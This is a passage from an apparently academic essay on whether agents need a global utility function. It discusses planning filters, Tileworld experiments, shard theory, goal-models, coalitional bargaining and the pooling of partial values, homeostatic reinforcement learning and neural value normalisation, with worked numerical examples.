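Bratman and his colleagues call the second step a compatibility filter and the third a filter override. The agent weighs only the options that pass the filter or trigger the override. Both checks have to take little computation, or the agent would save none by using them.

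Such an agent's plans also help settle what to think about. *Planning Agents*, a paper by the philosopher John Pollock, takes a related view. It allows that people may spend more time working out what is true than what to do, but treats the first activity as serving the second. The woman looks up train times because her plan raises the question. She doesn't first compare the value of learning them with that of learning everything else she doesn't know.

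A filter will sometimes give the wrong result. The dinner might have led to a better job, and she will never find out. A more sensitive override would catch more of these opportunities, but it would also make her consider many invitations she would still refuse.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Tileworld is a simulated grid that researchers built to test how agents cope with change. In the original version, an agent pushes tiles into holes that appear and disappear. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version in which the agent scored points by reaching the holes itself. They measured its score as a share of the points available.

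They varied how fast the world changed, how long the agent took to plan and how many steps it carried out before planning again. A bold agent finished its current plan before making another, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones spent time confirming plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed sooner that a hole had closed or a new one had opened. Later Tileworld experiments replicated and extended these results, and also showed that the value of filtering depends significantly on the environment.

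A simple calculation, separate from the experiments, shows how this can happen. Suppose every hole is eight steps away when an agent first aims for it. Half of all holes close within the time it takes to walk 100 steps in a slow world, or four steps in a fast one. Planning takes as long as either a quarter of a step or a whole step. The bold agent plans once and walks all eight steps, even if the hole has closed. The cautious agent plans before each step and gives up if the hole has closed. A third agent plans once but watches the hole, which takes no extra time, and gives up as soon as it closes. The table gives the average number of holes each agent reaches in the time it takes to walk 100 steps.

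| Agent | Slow world, quick planning | Fast world, quick planning | Slow world, slow planning | Fast world, slow planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 11.4 | 2.9 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| Cautious | 9.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Watches its hole | 11.8 | 5.5 | 10.8 | 4.6 |

A cautious agent does better than a bold one only when the world changes fast and planning is quick. If planning is slow, the cautious agent takes so long to reach a hole that in a fast world the hole has usually closed. The agent that watches its hole does best in all conditions, since it gets the main benefit of caution without the repeated planning. It works like a filter override with a single trigger. In real life, watching for the right event usually takes effort, and someone has to know which event matters.

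Tileworld supports one claim of the planning view, that an agent can do better by refusing to reconsider its plans. It offers less support for doing without a common scale. Agents earn points for every hole they fill, and the experimenters used those points to decide which agents did well. If filling some holes had earned money and filling others had earned friendship, the experimenters could not have chosen a winner without a way to compare the two.

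### One master plan, improved piece by piece

Committing to a plan is worthwhile only if the plan is reasonably good. In *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, Pollock argues that an agent should choose its actions indirectly, by choosing plans that prescribe them. He still evaluates plans by expected value, but he denies that an agent can simply choose the plan with the highest expected value.

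Suppose a woman can spend all Saturday at a museum, which is worth 10 to her. She could instead have lunch with a friend, worth 6, or spend the afternoon on her research puzzle, worth 7. Lunch and the puzzle fit into the same day and are worth 13 together, but she would choose the museum if she compared the three plans one by one. So whether she should adopt a plan depends on which other plans it would rule out, as well as on its own value.

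Comparing larger plans, such as plans for the whole of Saturday, doesn't solve the problem. Saturday's plan may affect Sunday's, and a good plan for the weekend can always be improved if she adds something useful on Monday. Pollock concludes that there is no optimal plan outside toy problems. Toy problems can have one because they have a fixed list of goals and a definite end.

This conclusion is a little too strong. A person's life also has an end, so in principle there could be a best plan for all of it. Choosing that plan would be the grand decision that Savage thought absurd as a practical task. Pollock's better argument is that such a plan would be too large. If it had to give an instruction for every combination of only 300 yes-or-no facts, it would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁹⁰. Nobody could write down or search for such a plan, so it couldn't guide an agent even if it existed.

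Pollock's alternative is locally global planning. The agent has one master plan made up of everything it currently intends to do. It starts with little or nothing in the plan and looks for changes that would improve it. If $M$ is the present master plan and $M'$ the plan after a change, the agent should make the change when

$$EV(M') - EV(M) > 0$$

where $EV$ is expected value. The planning is local because the agent works on small pieces, and global because it judges each piece by its effect on the whole plan. The agent can act on its master plan at any time, and it need not believe that the plan is the best possible.

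The agent does not have to evaluate the whole plan for every change, either. If the master plan includes a dental appointment in March, that appointment contributes the same amount to $M$ and $M'$, so it cancels out when the woman changes her Saturday plans. Pollock lets an agent assume that separate plans don't affect each other until it finds a reason to think they do. This makes planning manageable, but the agent may miss an interaction it never thought to look for, such as a late Friday that would spoil the museum.

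An agent that makes only one swap at a time can also get stuck. If the woman already intends to visit the museum, replacing the visit with lunch lowers the value of her Saturday from 10 to 6, and replacing it with the puzzle lowers the value to 7. She finds the better plan only if she considers replacing the visit with both lunch and the puzzle. Pollock's theory permits such changes, but it can't guarantee that she will think of them.

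### What counts as an improvement

To apply Pollock's test, the woman must assign numerical values to lunch, the puzzle and the museum in the same unit. Otherwise she can't know that lunch and the puzzle together are better than the museum. So although Pollock gives up the search for the best plan, he keeps a common scale for everything the master plan might contain. In this respect he is much closer than Simon to the defenders of a global utility function.

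She could use a weaker test, under which a change is an improvement only if it makes the plan better in some respect and worse in none. This test needs no common scale, and it lets her fill an empty Sunday or replace a slow train with a faster one at the same price. But it would not let her swap the museum for lunch and the puzzle, because she would lose the museum. It would not allow the reverse swap either, so she would have to keep whichever plan she made first.

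She is then like the owner of the Fabergé egg, who neither prefers the album to the egg nor is indifferent between the two. She wastes nothing by keeping her plan. But if she does think lunch and the puzzle would make a better Saturday, the weaker test stops her from acting on that judgment.

The same question comes up when someone decides what may override a filter. Suppose she will give up a planned evening for paid work only if it brings in at least 200 dollars. That threshold is a rough price for an evening, and like Robert's price for a life, it has to stay the same wherever she could trade one evening for another like it. But an override for family emergencies can be a simple rule without a price, at least until two emergencies happen at once.

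An agent with standards and plans can therefore put off many comparisons and will never have to make some of them. Suppose the person with one free hour and three unsolved problems has promised to ring her friend tonight, intends to do the tax form tomorrow and keeps the puzzle for Sundays. She can call her friend without asking how much any of the three matters. If she then learns that the tax form is due at midnight, her plans conflict, and she needs a rough view of whether a fine is worse than breaking her promise, but she still doesn't need to know what the puzzle is worth.

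## The case for many partial values inside one agent

Some theorists think a person's decisions come from many parts, each concerned with only a few things, and that no part ranks everything. On this view, when a woman plans to call her friend tonight and do her tax form tomorrow, the two plans may come from different parts of her.

### Rewarding the salesman

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, held an early version of this view. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described a mind as a large collection of simple processes, which he called agents. The book's section "Local Responsibility" uses a wholesale business to compare two ways of training these agents.

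Alice owns the business and asks her manager, Bill, to increase sales. Bill tells a salesman, Charles, to sell more radios. Charles wins a large and profitable order, but radios are in short supply and the firm can't deliver them. Alice can blame Bill, who should have checked the stock. Charles gets a reward under a local scheme, which rewards each agent for helping achieve its supervisor's goal, but not under a global scheme, which rewards only agents that help achieve the top-level goal.

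A local scheme is easy to build, because giving credit requires looking only at an agent and its supervisor. A global scheme has to trace an unbroken chain of achieved subgoals from Charles's sale up to Alice's aim. Learning is also slower under a global scheme. If Charles does his job well but four other steps must also succeed, each with a 70% chance, he is rewarded only 24% of the time. The rest of the time, he learns nothing from having done what Bill asked.

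Minsky thought the global scheme was appropriate when mistakes are very dangerous or when there is plenty of time, since Charles might eventually learn to check the stock himself. The local scheme lets many agents improve at once, each at its own task. Minsky supposed that minds have both options and learn when to use each.

Credit also has to depend on circumstances. A child building a tower may need to push one block aside to make room for another. If her success taught her that pushing is useful in general, she would have trouble building other towers.

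Charles can do his job without ranking radios against anything else. But the example is about how parts learn, and an order nobody can deliver counts as a failure only when judged by Alice's aim. If every reward were local, all the staff could satisfy their supervisors while the firm went bankrupt.

### How a shard forms

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) sets out shard theory, an account of how values tied to circumstances could form. It gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile, which activates her brain's reward centre. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and she becomes more likely to have similar thoughts in similar situations. The result is a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts.

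Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who tastes juice. The sugar triggers inborn reward circuitry, which strengthens whatever processes in the brain had just led to drinking. This circuitry cannot recognise a juice pouch. David Udell's *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, suggests that the circuitry might use a crude rule, strengthening whatever was active in the last thirty seconds but not just before that. The rule will sometimes strengthen a random twitch, but twitches don't reliably lead to sugar, so they gain little over many repetitions, while useful steps link together. If crying brings an adult with a lollipop, and the sight of a lollipop sets off reaching, the baby's crying and reaching both get stronger.

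As the baby learns to plan, the juice shard starts to affect which plans the baby makes. Pope and Turner call this bidding. The shard influences planning in ways that led to juice in the past, rather than voting directly on what to do. For example, it might bring a memory of juice to mind, which makes the baby more likely to plan to get some. When no juice is in sight, the juice shard may be inactive, and a shard for playing with adults may have more influence. The baby might therefore go back and forth between an interesting adult and a bottle.

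This account also covers how an agent chooses what to think about. The thought of juice comes up because it has led to reward before, and the agent doesn't have to estimate the value of thinking it. The method's weakness is its reliance on the past. If a helpful thought has never occurred in such a situation, the shard is no more likely to produce it than any other thought.

Udell thinks shard theory also explains why people resist some changes to their own values. For example, someone might turn down the best law school that accepted her because she fears a legal career would make her more selfish, even though it would pay for many things she wants. On Udell's account, her other shards influence the decision before years of reward strengthen the selfish one. He argues that the choice is puzzling if she has one fixed utility function and treats a career only as a means. A defender of such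 functions could answer that the outcomes she values include the kind of person she becomes.

Udell regards shards as the form a utility function takes in an agent too limited to hold a ranking of all possible worlds, not as an alternative to utility functions. Each shard is then like one term in the function. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the agent would behave roughly as though it maximised a blend of the terms, but with bad negotiation it might alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar.

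Another defender of shard theory describes utility as a contextual yardstick. An agent that likes both ice cream and diamonds needs some way to trade them off when it can pursue only one, but that doesn't mean it tries to produce as much of either as possible everywhere. This is a fair warning against assuming that every utility function implies an all-consuming goal. But the agent still has to value the goods consistently relative to each other wherever it can exchange them, or it can lose some of them through trading, as Alice the trader lost fruit.

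### Too vague to test?

Critics object that nobody has defined a shard exactly or shown how to find the shards in a particular agent. The theory also does not specify what form bids take, how much weight each shard has or how a planner combines the bids into an action. If a theorist can explain any action by naming a shard for it, the theory has the same fault Doyle found in preferences chosen to fit any behaviour.

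Defenders reply that shard theory does rule out some explanations, because every shard needs a history of reinforcement. This requirement restricts explanations a good deal when researchers control the history, as they do when training a neural network, but much less for an adult whose history nobody recorded.

Genes account for part of the variation in people's political attitudes, which also seems hard to reconcile with a theory that derives values from learning. Genes could affect attitudes by changing how the brain learns, as they may do for mathematical ability, but the theory does not predict which attitudes would result.

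Udell also has no good explanation for why people get better with age at recognising their past mistakes, sometimes long after any reward or punishment. He thinks shard theory will probably not work out, though he considers its rivals poorly supported too. A commenter on *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* considers the theory incomplete in important ways but not wrong, and thinks its uses so far have probably caused more mistakes than progress.

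### The architect's picture

Someone could accept that values are partial without accepting this account of how they form. In *On Goal-Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes describing goals as models of how an agent wants the world to be, comparable to its model of how the world is. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A typical utility function covers every state of the world but depends on simple features, such as how much people consume, while a goal-model may be detailed but apply to only a small range of possibilities.

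His example is the goal of building a great cathedral. An architect can't judge a cathedral by scoring its features separately, because the parts have to fit together. Suppose the nave and the tower can each be Gothic or Romanesque, and she prefers any cathedral in a single style to any mixed one. If a Gothic tower scored higher than a Romanesque one, a Romanesque nave would be better with a Gothic tower. If it scored lower, a Gothic nave would be better with a Romanesque tower. If the two scored the same, the choice of tower would never matter.

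This rules out adding up scores for the parts, but the architect could still have a utility function that gave each whole cathedral a number. Ngo's stronger point is that she may have no idea whether she would take a 60% chance of one design over an 80% chance of another. He thinks that part of what makes architects great is their refusal to compromise. She can still build without knowing which gamble she would take, because when she sees that the north wall is lower than her picture requires, she can raise it. Similarly, a rocket fixed on a target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss on the left or on the right.

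Her picture is not enough when money runs short. Suppose it includes both the vault and the rose window, but she can afford only one. To judge which unfinished building would be closer to the picture, she has to weigh a missing vault against a missing window, so she needs an exchange rate after all, though only for this cathedral.

Ngo accepts that steady correction works best near the goal. A high-school student who wants to run a large company has to choose between distant plans by their chances of success. He suggests that such choices may come from another kind of correction, in which people keep their lives in line with identities such as "I'm successful". This explains how someone could choose a career without a global ranking, but identities can conflict, as goals can.

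A comment beneath the post describes a simple program that works from a desired result without a utility function. It learns to predict what players of a game do, then chooses its own moves by predicting what a player who goes on to win would do. The comment says that this takes little computation and works fairly well, but does not reliably pick the move most likely to win. Suppose 90% of players make a safe move and win half the time, while the other 10% make a bold move and win 80% of the time. Among the winners, 85% played safe, so the program plays safe 85% of the time, even though the bold move is more likely to win.

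### What the bids are measured in

The architect's exchange rate is an example of the main difficulty for partial values, which is that bids can't be compared without a common unit. If one part of a person rates things out of 10 and another rates them out of 1,000, the second will usually outbid the first, whatever is at stake.

A designer can supply the unit for comparing values. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes a household agent whose motives come from a psychological theory of basic human values. The agent multiplies each measurable change in the world by a weight that belongs to its "persona" and adds up the results. Five units of cleanliness beat two units of knowledge if the weights are equal, but if knowledge has three times the weight of cleanliness, knowledge wins 6 to 5.

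Evolution can also supply a common unit. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes how a lamprey, a parasitic fish, chooses what to do. Separate regions of its brain handle tracking prey, fleeing and other behaviours, and each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest through. When a predator is near, the signal for fleeing is much stronger than the one for nest building. The common unit is signal strength, and the fish doesn't need to rank outcomes. But the signals lead to sensible choices only because lampreys with badly adjusted signals left fewer descendants. No such process has adjusted a person's concern for her friend against her interest in a puzzle.

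In 2025 Ngo proposed coalitional agency, a theory of agents as coalitions. An agent's parts would settle beliefs through prediction markets, actions through auctions and values through voting. In a prediction market, participants trade tickets that pay one token if an event happens. If a ticket sells for 0.7 tokens, the price implies a probability of 0.7. These institutions let people with different aims act together without first agreeing on how to rank everything, but each has its own requirements.

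An auction between the parts of an agent needs a common currency. Suppose a woman has one free hour on each of two evenings, and one part of her cares about her friend while another cares about her puzzle. The friend part values the first evening at 8 and the second at 2, because the friend is in trouble now. The puzzle part values them at 50 and 40 on its own scale. If they bid these numbers, the puzzle part wins both evenings. If each part instead gets ten tokens to divide between the evenings in proportion to its values, the friend part bids 8 and 2, and the puzzle part bids about 5.6 and 4.4. The friend part then wins the first evening and the puzzle part wins the second. Multiplying the puzzle part's values by a hundred would not change its bids, because the tokens measure only how much it values one evening relative to the other.

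The tokens therefore remove the need to compare the two scales, but something still has to determine how many each part gets. With twenty tokens instead of ten, the puzzle part would bid about 11.1 and 8.9 and win both evenings, so the budgets now act as weights. In shard theory, past reinforcement would presumably set the budgets, but that doesn't show whether they are the right ones.

A vote needs no currency, since each part only has to rank the options. But a vote ignores how much is at stake for each part, so two mild preferences outweigh one desperate need. It can also produce a loop. Suppose three parts rank the uses of an hour like this:

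| Part | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | tax form | friend | puzzle |
| B | friend | puzzle | tax form |
| C | puzzle | tax form | friend |

One majority of the woman's parts puts the tax form before the friend, another puts the friend before the puzzle, and a third puts the puzzle before the tax form. If she followed the majority every time, a dealer could exploit her just as the dean exploited the professor, even though each part's ranking is consistent. Voting in a fixed order would prevent the loop, but the order would then determine which option wins.

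Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study when every part gains by joining a larger agent. They represent each part $i$ by the probabilities $P_i$ it gives to outcomes, with more probable outcomes counting as more desirable. A part's utility for an outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$. If the whole agent's utility is a weighted sum of these, its own probabilities are

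$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ sum to one and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is logarithmic pooling. Under linear pooling, the whole simply averages the parts' probabilities, which amounts to choosing one part at random and letting it decide.

Suppose two equally weighted parts both strongly favour a walk but disagree about the alternatives. The table gives the probabilities and each part's average utility.

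| | Walk | Film | Museum | Average utility of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.375 |
| Second part alone | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.375 |
| Linear pooling | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |

Logarithmic pooling makes both parts better off because it moves probability towards the outcome they both favour. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some parts without harming others. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every part only if there are at least three outcomes, and for some groups of parts no choice of positive weights makes every part better off.

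The model gets its common unit from its definition of utility. A part's utilities can't all be multiplied by a hundred, because its probabilities must still sum to one. Lee and colleagues chose this definition because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text. That reason doesn't apply to a person's concern for her friend. Someone must also choose the weights, and once they are fixed, the whole agent has a utility function over all the outcomes being considered.

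Bargaining comes closest to avoiding a common unit. Under John Nash's rule, the parties choose the option with the largest product of gains, each measured from what that party would get without an agreement. Suppose that without an agreement the woman wastes her hour and both parts gain nothing. Each minute with her friend is worth 1 to the friend part, and each minute on the puzzle is worth 10 to the puzzle part. The product is largest when each part gets thirty minutes. Multiplying one part's scale by a hundred multiplies every product by a hundred, so the best split stays the same.

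The split depends on what would happen without an agreement. If she would otherwise drift into half an hour of puzzling and waste the rest, the part of her that values her friend gets only fifteen minutes, however much the friend matters. Bargains must also be kept, which is why John and David signed a contract about their pizza. A shard that is active only in some contexts may have no influence when it is time to keep a bargain.

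Bargaining separately over each decision also causes waste. Suppose the woman is fresher on the second evening, so a minute on the puzzle is worth 20 instead of 10. If the parts bargain over each evening separately, they split both hours equally, and the friend part gains 60 in total and the puzzle part 900. If she gave the whole first hour to her friend and the whole second hour to the puzzle, the friend part would still gain 60, but the puzzle part would gain 1,200. Nash's rule selects this plan if the parts bargain over both evenings together.

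The better plan fits any fixed exchange rate between 10 and 20 units of the puzzle part's utility for one unit of the friend part's. The woman then acts as if she had a single utility function for the two evenings, although no part of her has a ranking that covers both concerns. That function covers only what the bargain covers. Udell makes a similar point about a common policy that satisfies every shard in the contexts where that shard is active. The policy can do anything in contexts where no shard is active, because no shard has preferences about them.

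## Whether context-dependent values are one global function in disguise

Suppose a woman prefers working on a research puzzle when rested and calling a friend when tired. A defender of a global utility function can argue that "the puzzle while rested" and "the puzzle while tired" are different outcomes, and that she assigns each a fixed utility. If this argument always works, context-dependent values are no alternative to a global function. Whether it does depends on how context affects her values, which theorists have modelled in several ways.

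### Weights that change with the situation

In the simplest model, an option $x$ has several attributes, and the weight of each attribute depends on the context $c$:

$$U(x;c) = \sum_i w_i(c)\,u_i(x)$$

This model fits the students whose preference between two jobs reversed with the task. Suppose one of them treats a vacation day as worth 400 dollars when she chooses a job and 850 when she names a matching salary. Adding the value of the vacation days to each salary gives:

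| Task | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 31,500 + 15 × 400 = 37,500 | 36,500 + 5 × 400 = 38,500 |
| Naming a salary | 31,500 + 15 × 850 = 44,250 | 36,500 + 5 × 850 = 40,750 |

The order changes when a day is worth 500 dollars. But the model allows any weights in any context, so it explains little until someone specifies how the weights depend on $c$.

### Rewards that depend on need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, do say what determines the weights. They define reward as the fall in an animal's distance from its ideal internal state. If $h_i$ is the present level of something the body regulates, such as water, and $h_i^*$ is its ideal level or set point, the distance is

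$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are adjustable. With $n = 2$ and $m = 1$, $D$ is the sum of the squared shortfalls. Suppose both set points are 10, water is at 4 and food is at 9. A unit of water lowers $D$ from 37 to 26, so it is worth 11. A unit of food lowers $D$ from 37 to 36, so it is worth 1. Once the animal has drunk five units, another unit of water is also worth only 1.

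Other exponents let one need suppress another, as happens in real animals. With $n = 3$ and $m = 2$, the unit of food is worth 1 to an animal that isn't thirsty but only about 0.03 to one whose water is at 4.

The exchange rate between water and food changes as the animal drinks, but $-D$ is a fixed function that assigns a number to every internal state, which makes it a global utility function for everything the model covers. Each reward is the difference between two values of $-D$, so a series of trades that each bring a positive reward can never return the animal to its starting state.

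Keramati and Gutkin also prove that if an animal discounts future rewards, the behaviour that brings it the most reward also keeps it closest to its set points over time, with later deviations discounted in the same way. The proof depends on discounting. Suppose reward is the drop in the squared shortfall, and an animal is 6 units short of water. It can drink its fill now for a reward of 36, or wait until it is 8 units short, for a reward of −28, and then drink its fill for 64. Without discounting, both plans add up to 36. If the animal counts the later reward at 90%, waiting adds up to only 29.6, so it drinks now.

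Such an animal can also act before it has a need. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up before getting cold, which makes sense if they value future states on the same scale as present ones.

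### Values scaled by the other options

The context can also be the other options available. Neurons have a limited range of firing rates, so the brain may have to rescale values to fit. Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, extend to choice a computation known from the senses. Divisive normalisation divides each signal by a constant plus the sum of all the signals:

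$$v_i' = \frac{v_i}{\sigma + \sum_j v_j}$$

Suppose two options are worth 10 and 8, and $\sigma$ is 2. The rescaled values are 10/20 and 8/20, a difference of 0.10. Adding a third option worth 10 changes these values to 10/30 and 8/30, a difference of about 0.067.

Dividing every value by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so a chooser who made no random errors would still rank 10 above 8. But if random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 affect the comparison, she ranks the two options correctly about 84% of the time when they are the only ones, and about 75% of the time when there is a third. *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences* (Webb, Glimcher and Louie, 2013) similarly derives from normalisation that the number and make-up of the options can make people less likely to choose the better one.

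The evidence for this formula is mixed. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found neurons in the monkey parietal cortex that encode the value of an option relative to the alternatives. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports divisive normalisation in a human brain region associated with value. But *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* concludes that the formula is not a good description of how people represent values they learn from rewards.

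One rival is range normalisation, which *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* bases on how neurons adapt to the available stimuli. A simple version subtracts the worst available value from each option's value, then divides by the gap between the best and worst. If two options are worth 10 and 8, their normalised values are 1 and 0. Adding a third option worth 10 keeps the difference between them at 1, while adding one worth 0 reduces it to 0.2.

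Both kinds of normalisation start with fixed values and change only how the chooser represents them, so context affects her choices but not her underlying values. We don't need to include the third option in the description of the outcome, because it affects only how often she makes a mistake.

### Utilities that change with the gamble

In experiments, people systematically violate the independence axiom, as many do in Allais's choices between numbered tickets. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed how much of expected utility analysis can survive without it. His agent ranks all lotteries by a function $V$, but $V$ need not be an average of utilities. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, describes $V$ as smooth but not linear in the probabilities. Near any lottery $F$, an expected utility therefore approximates it:

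$$V(G) - V(F) \approx \sum_x \big[G(x) - F(x)\big]\,U(x;F)$$

Here $F(x)$ and $G(x)$ are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome $x$, and $U(x;F)$ is the local utility function at $F$. This function ranks small changes to $F$, but the agent may need a different one after a large change in risk.

Suppose a person values lotteries by

$$V = M + 10q^2$$

where $M$ is her average winnings in hundreds of dollars and $q$ is her chance of winning anything. In Allais's first choice, a certain 2,400 dollars scores 24 + 10 = 34. The risky option, which pays slightly more on average but may pay nothing, scores 24.09 + 9.80 = 33.89, so she takes the certain money. In the second choice, 34 tickets that pay 2,400 dollars score 8.16 + 1.16 = 9.32, and 33 tickets that pay 2,500 score 8.25 + 1.09 = 9.34. Now she takes the larger prize.

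Her local utility is $x + 20q$ for any prize $x$ and 0 for winning nothing. Besides the money, each percentage point of her chance of winning is therefore worth about 0.2 to her when she is almost certain to win, but less than 0.07 when her chance is one in three. This difference is why she makes both of Allais's choices.

She can compare any two lotteries, so her preferences are complete, but the utility she assigns to 2,400 dollars depends on the rest of the lottery. Money pumps against violations of independence apply to her if, as Gustafsson assumes, the options she has already passed up should not affect her choices.

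### When the rewriting is empty

A defender of expected utility can try to bring Allais's choosers back under a single function. Winning nothing after giving up a certain 2,400 dollars may hurt more than winning nothing on a long shot. If the two are different outcomes, one function can give them different numbers and fit both choices. The same method works on any context-dependent function. We treat the outcome and its context together as a larger outcome and define

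$$U^*(x,c) = U(x;c)$$

But if every occasion counts as a new context, no two choices can conflict, and the function fits any behaviour, which was Doyle's worry.

In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, the philosopher Adrian Piper illustrates the problem with Sylvester, who must choose between dentistry and poetry. He decides that he would be happier as a rich dentist, but then finds himself writing poems, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his practice, which troubles him. A theorist could say that Sylvester's priorities have changed to favour poetry, so he is still maximising utility, but then any action would satisfy the theory. The theorist could instead deny that writing poetry is a genuine action, but Piper replies that if anything counts as an action, writing poetry does.

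To avoid this, the theorist can list in advance which features of a context count. If hunger is on the list and the day of the week is not, someone who is equally hungry on Tuesday and Thursday must rank bread and olives the same way on both days. Keramati and Gutkin's model meets this condition because researchers can measure an animal's water level before it chooses. The appeal to regret in Allais's case is weaker unless something other than the choices, such as how people feel after losing, shows that the regret is real.

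Even a good list may not produce a global function, since the numbers for each context can have their own zero and unit. Suppose the woman gives the puzzle 6 and the call 4 when rested, and the puzzle 1 and the call 3 when tired. If she is tired, taking a nap before she starts seems to raise the value of her best option from 3 to 6. But doubling the tired numbers and adding 1 gives 3 and 7, which represent the same preferences while she is tired but make staying tired seem better than napping.

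Her choices within each state cannot settle the question. She needs a ranking across the two states because she can influence which one she will be in. For the thirsty animal, $-D$ provides that ranking. A person whose concerns come and go may not have one, but she doesn't need one for contexts she can't control.

### When it hides a loss

Suppose an agent gives 3 units of A for 1 of B in one context, and 1 unit of B for 1 of A in another. It starts with 10 A and passes through both contexts. After the first trade it has 7 A and 1 B, and after the second it has 8 A. It loses 2 A each round, so four rounds leave it with 2 A.

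The function $U^*$ fits these trades. B is worth at least 3 A in the first context and at most 1 A in the second, so each trade is acceptable in its own context. Yet the agent ends the first round with 8 A and no B, when it could have kept 10 A and no B. If it wants more A in both contexts, it is worse off by either set of weights. $U^*$ does not represent this loss because it treats the B the agent buys and the B it sells as different goods.

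Sometimes the values really do differ between contexts. A thirsty traveller who gives three meals for a bottle of water and drinks it has got what she wanted, even if she would give much less for water the next day. Someone who buys an umbrella in the rain and sells it cheaply in the sun has stayed dry in between. Rates can therefore differ safely between contexts when the agent uses what it buys, but if it only carries B unused into the next context and trades it back, it loses the difference between the rates and gets nothing for it.

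Some psychologists doubt that there is a common scale on which to set such rates. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people compare options only by "covering values", each of which applies in a particular context. In their example, a university chooses between two candidates. The first has a higher h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite her work (62 against 40), but a lower teaching score (4 out of 10 against 7). Walasek and Brown think research value and teaching value have no common scale, so selectors who consider only this pair must decide by one or the other.

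But selectors usually make more than one appointment. Suppose they choose the better teacher here, giving up 22 h-index points for 3 teaching points. In another search they choose the better researcher, giving up 4 teaching points for 11 h-index points. The opposite choices would have given the department 11 more h-index points and 1 more teaching point. If the department cares about its totals, it has done worse on both measures, even if nobody can say how many h-index points a teaching point is worth. If it wanted one specialist teacher and one specialist researcher, it may have lost nothing.

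People also carry values from one context into another where they don't fit. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) describes an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. In a later test, they tended to choose the less punishing option, which they had learned to prefer in its pair, over the less rewarding one, which they had learned to avoid. This was a mistake, because the option they chose sometimes brought punishments and the one they rejected sometimes brought rewards. Including the original pairs in the description of the outcomes could make these choices fit one global function, but here it would only disguise the mistake.

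### Whether the brain uses one currency

Hayden and Niv think such results fit a brain that learns what to do without working out what each option is worth. They reject the common-currency hypothesis, which holds that the brain chooses by comparing options on a single scale of value. *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes a common scale as mathematically necessary for consistent choices. But an agent can choose consistently without computing any values, as Doyle's traveller did by copying a companion.

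The evidence for a common currency comes largely from brain recordings. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) reviews studies in which activity in certain brain regions rises with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and many other goods, and also predicts the rates at which people exchange these goods. In *Common Sense in Choice* (Shuster and Levy, 2018), people chose between a safe option and a lottery presented either visually or aloud. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the lottery's value in both cases, and a program trained to read values from brain activity in the visual trials could also read them in the spoken ones.

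Hayden and Niv reply that value is hard to separate from attention, vigour and other things that accompany it. In an early monkey study, neurons responded more strongly to an option when it appeared with a worse one than when it appeared with a better one. A signal like this seems to reflect a comparison the brain has already made, rather than a value it could use to make one. Studies also disagree about the orbitofrontal cortex, the region most often associated with economic value. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* claims that the region's value signals help cause choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals do not need the region for simple choices between options whose values they have experienced directly. Both could be right if the region matters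 only for some kinds of choice.

Hayden and Niv also worry about circularity. If the value of an apple can depend on whether someone has just looked at an orange, then value can explain any choice and adds nothing to a record of recent events. They propose a stricter test of whether neurons encode value on a common scale, in which the response to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should match the response to a single offer of 0.2 ml. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tested whether values add up in this way.

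They propose instead that the brain learns tendencies to act. An action becomes more likely when it turns out better than expected and less likely when it turns out worse. Suppose four actions bring an animal 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough learning, its tendencies to perform them might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always takes the third action and gets as much juice as it can, but its tendencies no longer show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

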